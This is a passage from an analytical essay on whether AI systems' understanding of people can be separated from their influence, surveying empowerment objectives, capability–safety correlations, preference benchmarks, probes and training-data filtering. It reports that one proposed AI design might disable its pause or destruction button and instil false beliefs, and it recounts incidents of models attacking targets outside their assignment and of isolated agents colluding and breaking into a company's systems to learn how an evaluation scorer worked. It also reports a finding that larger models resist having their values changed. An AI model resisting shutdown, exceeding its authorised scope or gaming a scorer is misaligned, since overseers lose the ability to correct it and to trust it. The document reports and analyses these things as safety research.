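| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The comparison with reward inference is less impressive than it looks because the assistant that inferred rewards was a poor example of the method. It did no better than a random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third.

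Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment sets a minimum for a person's average reward, provided the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The minimum applies to the average over these possible goals, so it may not hold for the goals a particular person has. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's options might get in the way. The researchers add that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and use it to handicap a political opponent.

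### Finishing the obvious part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants, which often write a large block of code that contains a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. Routine code is easy to predict, so typing it reveals little about where the program is going. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the routine code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

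They find the stopping point with a language model that estimates how likely each piece of text is. From existing programs, they take the longest continuation for which:

−log P(continuation given the text so far) < η

Suppose the model gives the next four pieces of code probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90% and 60%. The probability that the whole continuation is right is 98% for one piece, 93% for two, 84% for three and 50% for four. If the threshold is 80%, roughly the value in the simulated tests, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

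In those tests a language model played the programmer. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people work on programming problems with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One, the empowering assistant, used their method, and the other was an untrained model limited to short suggestions. When asked which they would rather use, 78% chose the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

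The empowering assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were about half as long. People may have liked it because it interrupted them less, a benefit that doesn't require a theory of empowerment. The estimate is also rough because it treats anything hard to predict as an important choice, so an unusual variable name can count as much as a decision about how the program should work.

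This assistant never estimates the programmer's goal, but it has to predict what the programmer will type to decide when to stop. Effective empowerment also depends on how people actually behave, so these methods learn parts of the human policy directly. A language model standing in for human programmers wrote the training programs, so the assistant learned what is obvious from a general model of how people write code.

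### Whose control

An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager. Yang and colleagues tested the problem in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid, where an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions affected later states less than they would have with an assistant that moved at random.

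| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowered the bystander when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large to be. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The empowering assistant assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

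Some of these cases involved no interference. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it. The percentages therefore count both harm and failure to help, so they don't show how often the bystander would have been better off with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Out of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less, and the assistant needed to know what actions the bystander could take, which would be hard for a scheduling assistant in an office of two hundred people.

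### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective for an AI that affects many people. Their AI considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates the probability V(g) that the person could achieve each one. The person's power is:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The paper suggests setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. A client who can be sure of getting either a house or early retirement has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A client with four possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever one they pick has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

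Heitzig and Potham penalise inequality when combining different people's power. Let X be the sum inside a person's logarithm. In the simplest version, the AI tries to minimise the total of 1/X across everyone. If two people have two certain options each, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the AI left one of them with a single option and gave the other a million, the total would rise to just over 1. So giving more power to a person who already has a choice can't make up for taking away someone else's last choice.

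The AI also adds up power over time, and it maximises the total only "softly", choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best. With the setting used in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, an action with half the expected loss of another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. They hope soft maximisation limits the damage if their measure leaves out something important about power.

They tested the objective in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple case. Most of their other predictions come from analysing simplified situations on paper. One is that an AI facing a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time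 would ask for confirmation twice before obeying an order.

Some predictions are less welcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. It would generally keep its pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it judged its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. A robot in the off-switch game stops deferring when it is confident about what people want, whereas this AI could stop when it is confident that it is useful.

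Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to shift power between people and between the present and the future. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. They point out that the AI would do these things only when doing so increased total human power, and they aren't sure whether to count them as faults. That is reassuring only if the measure of human power is right, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach. They single out the risk that the AI would adopt a convenient but inaccurate picture of how people behave.

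### What the assistant still has to know

None of these objectives requires an assistant to learn a client's current goal. Heitzig and Potham's AI still needs a list of goals that people might have, and they suggest deriving it from what language models have learned about human goals. The choice of list affects how the AI values a person's options. Suppose an adviser can offer a client either 64 nearly identical index funds or a choice between a house and early retirement. If every fund counts as a separate outcome, the funds provide 6 bits of mutual information and the other choice provides 1. The adviser needs to know that people hardly care which index fund they own, and it can't learn that from mutual information.

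The assistant also has to know people's limits. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options to offer someone is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably that person picks the option that suits them. When ζ is 2, this is about 6 options for a β of 2 and 19 for a β of 3. They suggest estimating β from observation, which runs into the same problem as estimating a client's error rate in the off-switch game. The assistant also needs a model of people's habits, social norms and beliefs about each other.

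An AI that knows people's limits but not their goals is close to Gorman and Armstrong's worst case. However, the AI they had in mind had goals of its own, and one that really tried to increase human power would have much less reason to exploit anyone. It would still need to know a lot about how people in general respond, and in the 2025 persuasion trial, that kind of knowledge increased an AI's influence more than information about individuals did.

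## How closely the two abilities are tied in current models

Most designs for separating understanding from influence exist only as proposals or in small games. Large language models already have some of both, so researchers can study the connection directly in them. They can check whether the models that understand people best are also the most capable, compare how fast the two abilities improve, or alter what a model represents about people and see what other abilities it loses.

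### One score behind many tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests that developers present as measures of safety mostly measure general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is the weighted sum:

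Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one test, and the squares of the weights w add up to 1. If all the weights were equal, each would be 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. A tiny Qwen model scored −7.6, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.9. This weighted sum accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

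Ren and colleagues then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety test, scoring every test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge, standing in for human raters, likes the model's answers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote for the model's answers over another model's | 0.62 |
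| ETHICS | The model recognises what people consider right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer back to them | −0.67 |

The average correlation between capability tests was 0.68, so MT-Bench was more strongly correlated with general capability than two capability tests typically were with each other.

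MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers, not whether the model can tell what they like. Someone who asks for a computer program will prefer one that runs, even if the model that wrote it knew nothing about them. ETHICS comes closer to testing how well a model understands people, and it had the strongest correlation. The sycophancy result also suggests that more capable models understood users better, because a model has to work out what a user believes before it can agree with them. But it could equally mean that these models were more inclined to flatter.

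These models were from 2024 and earlier. Later studies have used a similar approach with newer models and different safety tests, but without the two human-preference measures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score for up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with higher scores tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they tended to refrain less from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, though the sample was too small to establish that the underlying relationship had changed.

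The developer also seemed to matter. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between companies accounted for about a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also warn that small samples can mislead, since an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested eighteen.

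Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which behaving well had a downside, such as disappointing a user or admitting a mistake. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, which they interpret as a general alignment factor. Mistral Large 3 came last, behind two of Mistral's smaller models, so size alone did not produce good behaviour. However, a single AI judge scored every scenario, and its biases could have made the behaviours look more closely related than they were. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examined Ren and colleagues' data and found little correlation between many of the safety tests, apart from three that all measured resistance to jailbreaks.

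### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Two abilities can rise together without depending on each other. Children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies because both increase with age. In language models, training computation could have the same effect as age. If understanding of people and skill at planning each had a correlation of 0.9 with training computation and were otherwise unrelated, they would still have a correlation of 0.81 with each other.

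The models in these comparisons also had very similar training. Their developers used large amounts of human writing and then usually human ratings, so anything that improved a model's knowledge of chemistry probably also improved its knowledge of people. A comparison of chatbots would leave out narrowly trained models such as AlphaFold, so it can't show what would happen if someone trained a model on chemistry alone.

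Capability scores don't measure influence either. A model that answers medical questions well has a skill that could bring influence, but how much influence it has depends on who listens to it and what they let it do. The correlations are good evidence about what happens when a developer trains a larger model in the usual way, but weak evidence about whether a developer could get one ability without the other.

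### Finding out what a user wants

Several tests measure a model's understanding of an individual more directly. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models plan trips for a simulated traveller who begins with a vague request. The traveller only hints at a preference, either when the model asks about the right subject or eventually if the conversation stalls. Someone who wants a direct flight might say that they have a tight schedule and don't want to spend long in transit. The model can search a database of flights, hotels and other services, and has to choose one option for each part of the trip.

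| Model | Searches that were valid | Messages that successfully probed a preference | Preferences the traveller revealed | Parts of the trip with a suitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 28% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 24% | 34% | 32% |

All three models were much better at operating the database than at asking useful questions. Drawing out more preferences did not guarantee a better trip. Claude 4 Sonnet got the traveller to reveal the most preferences but made slightly worse choices than GPT-4o. GPT-4o also played the traveller, which may have given it an advantage.

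Qian and colleagues then let the models submit several options for each part of the trip and counted only the best one. GPT-4o included a suitable choice 73% of the time, although it had uncovered only 15% of the preferences. An assistant can make up for knowing little about someone by offering more options, much as the AIs in the persuasion trials could make many arguments without knowing which would appeal.

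*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on a preference the user mentioned earlier. For example, a user says they don't like jazz, talks about other things, and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The test, PrefEval, contains 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions, and each preference appears in one direct and two indirect forms. After ten unrelated exchanges, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

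The researchers also tried reminding the model, just before it answered, to consider the user's stated preferences. The reminder did not repeat those preferences. The table shows the results for questions about restaurants.

| Model | 10 exchanges, no reminder | 10 exchanges, reminder | 300 exchanges, no reminder | 300 exchanges, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
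| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

In a short conversation, Gemini could find and follow the user's preference when reminded, but rarely did so otherwise. After 300 exchanges, reminders no longer helped Gemini or Claude, so they had probably lost track of the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, could still use the preference.

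Researchers still use PrefEval, but often in a different form. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) has models choose among four answers, so guessing would score 25% and the results are hard to compare with earlier ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that newer models still followed preferences less well as conversations grew longer, most clearly in OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

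*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes change after a life event. One user likes exploring ideas through Socratic questions until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick from five options the reply that suits her now.

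Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This can happen because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, so a model that ignored the user's history would tend to choose the same wrong answers. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the outdated one more often than if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

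Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations did not help two of the newest models, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Their main difficulty was therefore working out what the event meant for the user's preferences. This may not always be possible, since a person who likes Socratic questions may still like them after becoming a chief executive. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 real people over 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the participants' planned events were followed by large changes in several related preferences. Even a perfect judge of people might therefore score well below 100%.

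### Acting alone for longer

Progress in autonomous work has been easier to track. METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's tasks were too short to give a reliable figure.

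The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a somewhat slower estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It found that METR's stricter horizon, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, doubled every 4.2 months. On AISI's own cyber tests, progress was ahead of the earlier trend.

We can't tell from these two sets of figures whether autonomy is improving faster than understanding. They have no common unit, and a time horizon can keep doubling after a test score nears its limit of 100%. The preference tests also used different questions and mostly different models, so their results don't form a trend. Claude Opus 4.5, which has results of both kinds, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person around five hours, and could identify a user's current preference about half the time on questions chosen to be difficult. The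 similar success rates don't mean that the two abilities are equally strong. To compare rates of progress, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same preference test, as METR does with its tasks.

The tasks also differ in how fully they define success. Success is defined for the model in a task with an automatic check, while HorizonBench measures whether the model can work out what success means. UserBench gives the fairest comparison because the same model both searches and asks questions within a single task, and performance was much better on searching than on asking questions. Its results are from 2025, though, and GPT-4o was already an old model by then.

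### Failing to know and failing to act

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The same month, The Next Web described AISI's tests of an early version of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, without being asked to, by tampering with software the targets relied on. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

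A model could do this because it misunderstood the assignment, lost track of a limit it had understood, or was pursuing something else. The preference tests suggest a way to find out. If a general reminder fixes the model's behaviour, as it did for Gemini in short conversations, the model had the information and didn't use it. If someone has to state the preference outright, as in HorizonBench, the model had failed to infer it.

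Developers can usually write an agent's authorised scope into its instructions, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation for exceeding that scope than for missing a traveller's unspoken wishes. But instructions can be vague, and an agent told to test one server might reasonably assume that a connected server was included. A developer could show a separate copy of the model the instructions and the proposed action, and ask whether the action was allowed. If the copy answered no, the model could recognise the limit, and the developer would still have to explain why the agent crossed it. The agent might only have overlooked the limit during a long task, in which case a reminder should help.

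Wang and colleagues' results show how far recognising harm and avoiding it can diverge. They asked models to judge whether recorded episodes were unsafe, and separately measured how much of a harmful task each model would complete. DeepSeek-V3 was the best judge of the 18 models that took both tests, with a balanced accuracy of 85%, but seven of the others completed less of the harmful tasks. Llama 3.1 8B judged barely better than chance and completed the least. The second test also counted a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama's result doesn't show that it was trying to avoid harm.

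An incident in July 2026 is harder to classify. During a cyber evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have broken into the company's systems mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked and what it would count as success. Kumar and Garrabrant had worried about something similar in an AI that models its inspectors.

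### What a grasp of human values shows

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether such failures are about knowledge or motive. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Barnett argued that its grasp of human values was good news that MIRI had not taken into account. He was referring to what MIRI had called the value identification problem, which is to find a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do. He argued that GPT-4 could already serve as a rough version of that function, because anyone could describe an outcome and ask the model to judge it. He did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

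Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict easily what people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered to his argument because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's own preferences, using methods that might not work even for a simple goal. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might well be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but friction in them isn't the main obstacle.

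Both sides can cite older writing. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", meaning that no training data could fully convey a category such as "good". That sounds like a problem of understanding, and GPT-4 is some evidence that training data can convey more of the category than many people expected. But by about 2013, researchers at MIRI were also arguing that an AI could know what people meant and not care.

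The more useful disagreement is about what developers can do with a model's understanding. They could, for instance, have an AI ask GPT-4 whether each plan is good before carrying it out. One critic replied that the AI could also phone a random person and ask them, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack most of the context, whereas a language model's understanding of values could be part of the same system that makes the plans.

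Another participant pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose training could lead an AI to aim either at what people value or at whatever they rate highly. If greater knowledge makes both goals ten times simpler to represent, training is no more likely than before to produce the right one. This objection weakens Barnett's argument regardless of what anyone at MIRI once believed.

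Barnett's point about timing is stronger. Gorman and Armstrong feared that an AI would become powerful before it had a good model of human preferences. GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly while its developers could still retrain it or switch it off. It is less clear whether understanding will also come before power for the preferences people would have after long deliberation, since even a very thoughtful person can't say exactly what those would be.

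Some participants also questioned the claim that language models only predict and don't prefer anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time.

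GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this if asked directly. If these choices reflect anything like values, a model can know which answer people approve of and still rank outcomes differently. By Mazeika and colleagues' measure, larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, but more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. Choices between one-line descriptions are thin evidence of what a model would do with real power, but they suggest that researchers can measure a model's preferences separately from its knowledge of human preferences.

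### Reading and editing a model's picture of the user

Changing one ability and watching the other can show whether they depend on each other, which correlations can't. Chen, Wu and colleagues did a version of this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, on an open Llama 2 chat model. The probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as the conversation went on. The researchers displayed these estimates beside the chat and let the user change them. When the user changed an estimate, the model's internal numbers shifted in the corresponding direction, and the model then answered as if it were talking to a different kind of person.

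So people can read and edit at least part of a chatbot's model of humans while the chatbot keeps working. A client could see that a chatbot adviser had assumed they were wealthy, and correct the assumption. But this changes only what the chatbot currently assumes about that client, and it can still assess the next one. The probes also find only the traits that researchers have thought to look for, and a trait such as "likely to panic in a crash" would need its own labelled examples.

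Mazeika and colleagues used similar probes to predict how a model ranked outcomes. They also retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The retraining reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training examples. If the method works more generally, developers could change a model's preferences without first removing its knowledge of people.

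### Damaging a model's theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. In a typical test, Anna puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves it to a cupboard. A reader with a theory of mind expects Anna to look for it in the drawer. In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (2025), Wu, Guo and colleagues searched for the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that matter most for answering such questions. Disturbing as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters, which would be 80,000 in a model with eight billion, made it much worse at answering them.

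The change that made the models worse at understanding people also made them worse at locating information in a text and at understanding language in general. The sensitive parameters were closely linked to the mechanism that tracks the relative positions of words. To answer the question about Anna, a model has to keep track of who did what and in which order, and it needs the same skill to follow a contract or a computer program.

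The experiment shows that a small part of a model can be necessary for an ability without being devoted to it. A car's headlights need the battery, for example, but so does its starter. The experiment mostly found components that social reasoning shares with the model's other abilities, though another method might isolate theory of mind more cleanly.

### Keeping a subject out of training

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning something in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents on the subject out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The reduction withstood as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300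 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation.

Filtering depends on finding the right documents, and it does harm both to miss a relevant document and to remove an irrelevant one. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of that name, is a way for developers to get more use out of the documents they have labelled. Normally, every training example can adjust every parameter. With gradient routing, developers let examples on a chosen subject adjust only a chosen part of the network, so knowledge of the subject collects there, and then they delete that part. Related facts in unlabelled documents may end up in the same part, because the network already handles the subject there.

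In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues used a refined version of this method to try to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. These experiments are good evidence that developers can build a model that is generally capable but ignorant of a particular science.

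Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove. A filter can recognise a virology paper by its vocabulary, but almost everything people write reveals something about them, as Christiano noted of spreadsheets and street maps. Filtering all of it out would leave something close to the training data for Hubinger's STEM AI. Gradient routing would have the same problem, because developers would have to send nearly every document to the part of the model they intended to delete.

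Filtered models' ability to use information in a conversation is also a bigger problem for knowledge about people than for knowledge about viruses. Someone asking about a virus has to find the dangerous details and supply them, but users supply information about themselves every time they talk to an assistant. A model that had never read any psychology could still learn from a client's messages that falling markets frighten them. Developers would also have trouble checking whether the filtering had worked, because they can test a model's knowledge of virology with a set of exam questions, but no comparable list covers everything that might help a model predict a person.

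Withholding narrower kinds of training data looks more feasible. Developers could leave out records of which messages changed people's minds, or which users bought something after seeing a particular advert. The reward model in the 2025 persuasion trial learned from records like these, and a model trained without them would lack that advantage. It would still have whatever persuasive skill it picked up from ordinary writing.

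## What demand for systems that understand users does to the balance

Developers have little commercial reason to withhold records of what persuades or pleases people from their systems, because the same records help them make products that people want. A client is more likely to keep paying for an assistant that knows what they mean by "a safe investment" than for one that has to ask every time. Developers will therefore teach their systems about users whether or not anyone thinks this makes AI safer. If the products sell, developers also get wider deployment, more data and more money to make their systems more capable in general.

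### How understanding users pays for capability

ChatGPT was released in late 2022 and reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to an estimate by the bank UBS quoted in a reader's comment on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using it each week by spring 2025.

Those users help OpenAI find out what people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In training, OpenAI rewards answers for being correct, safe, helpful and liked by users, among other things. Before a release, it also tests the new model with a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how they use it. A company with more users can run larger trials, and a trial with a hundred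 times as many people can detect a difference about a tenth of the size.

Demand for systems that understand users doesn't depend on safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that recommender, advertising, search and translation systems use human feedback or revealed preferences to improve.

This link between understanding and influence comes from the market, so it could survive even if researchers learned to separate the two abilities inside a network. A developer could sell an assistant that understands its customers and spend the profits on a chip-design system that contains no information about people. Developers could also fund capability by selling products that don't understand users, such as protein-folding programs, but these have far fewer potential buyers than a good assistant, which almost anyone might buy.

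### An illustration with two numbers

A simple model shows when a gain in understanding is worth the influence that comes with it. Suppose a system has influence w and does what people want with probability p. For each unit of influence, people gain 1 when the system does what they want and lose 9 when it doesn't. On average, the system is worth:

w × [p − 9(1 − p)] = w(10p − 9)

All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

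| Probability of doing what people want (p) | Influence (w) | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.85 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.85 halves the loss if influence stays the same. If the improvement also makes the system so popular that its influence rises to 2.5, people end up worse off. With these numbers, the improvement helps people only if influence less than doubles.

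More influence helps when p is above 0.9, but that threshold depends on the stakes. If a mistake did only as much harm as a success did good, as it might when an assistant recommends a film, the threshold would be 0.5. If a mistake did 99 times as much harm, the threshold would be 0.99. The same assistant could therefore deserve more influence over which films a client watches but less over their savings.

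The order of the improvements also matters. Suppose a developer will raise p from 0.80 to 0.95 and w from 1 to 2.5, one in the first year and the other in the second. If p rises first, the two years are worth 0.5 and 1.25. If w rises first, they are worth −2.5 and 1.25. Both orders lead to the same system, but the total value is 3 lower when w rises first. Gorman and Armstrong had a similar worry about an AI becoming powerful before it understands people's preferences, but they feared a loss that nobody could later reverse.

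So far the example has assumed that the system is trying to help and fails only through ignorance or clumsiness. Now suppose there is an 85% chance that it is trying to help, and that otherwise it never does what people want when it matters. If a helpful system understands people correctly with probability k, then:

p = 0.85 × k

When k is 0.94, p is about 0.80. Perfect understanding would raise p only to 0.85, still below the threshold, so developers would have to improve the system's motives before it made sense to give it more influence. If the system isn't trying to help, everything it learns about people makes it better at getting its way.

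A system with goals of its own might also behave well while it has little influence, because people could still correct it. Tests at w = 1 would then give a p close to 1, and the developer would discover the true value only after raising w. The formula treats p as independent of w, which is safest to assume for a system that is trying to help.

### The dispute over research priorities

If understanding users also brings influence, safety researchers have to decide whether to work on improving that understanding. Many aim for what Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, calls "differential progress", which advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general.

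Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that teaching models what users want can fail this test. Recent language models learn people's preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code, and "users prefer smarter models", so training on those preferences can make a model more capable in general. They call this side effect a capabilities externality. In their view, a more capable system might avoid more mistakes, but it might also do more damage or help someone malicious.

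They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capability. Their example is anomaly detection, a system's ability to notice unusual inputs. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, so a new method contributes only if it improves detection more than greater accuracy alone would. Applying the same standard to human preferences would mean comparing a new training method with what developers would get anyway by building a larger model.

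Hendrycks and Mazeika's strongest argument is that researchers could instead work on the many safety problems that get little attention, since plenty of people already work on general capability. Some researchers reply that they need more capable systems before they can study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are enough important problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can use more capable systems once others have built them.

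In the two-number example, requiring safety to improve proportionally more than capability would be stricter than necessary. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.85 is a 6% increase, but it offsets any increase in influence of less than 100%. Above the threshold, more influence is good even if p doesn't rise. But nobody knows p or the threshold for a real system, which is a reason to prefer a cautious rule.

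Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers model lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of preferences about tasks. This may not avoid the problem, since *Safetywashing* found that scores on a test of everyday moral judgement also correlated with general capability.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and in 2023 he still thought the work had been worthwhile. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. More ambitious proposals, including some in which AIs help people judge other AIs, also depend on training a system with a limited supply of expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even this first step was impractical.

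He thought the harm was small. RLHF made AI more useful, but it didn't seem to increase the abilities most directly relevant to danger. Simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He said that keeping AI bad at doing what people want in order to slow it down was like opposing improvements to the tax code in order to keep taxes painful and unpopular. He also argued that if developers held RLHF back, people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

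One critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had refuted much of this. He said ChatGPT differed from GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, almost only in its use of RLHF, which made it fit to sell by keeping it from saying things that would embarrass OpenAI. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its free, easy interface and to the public's surprise at what language models could already do. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model on examples of good conversations instead.

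The critic then pointed to Sydney, an early chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since other models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as much. Comparing two products from the same developer, one with RLHF and one without, would provide better evidence than Sydney.

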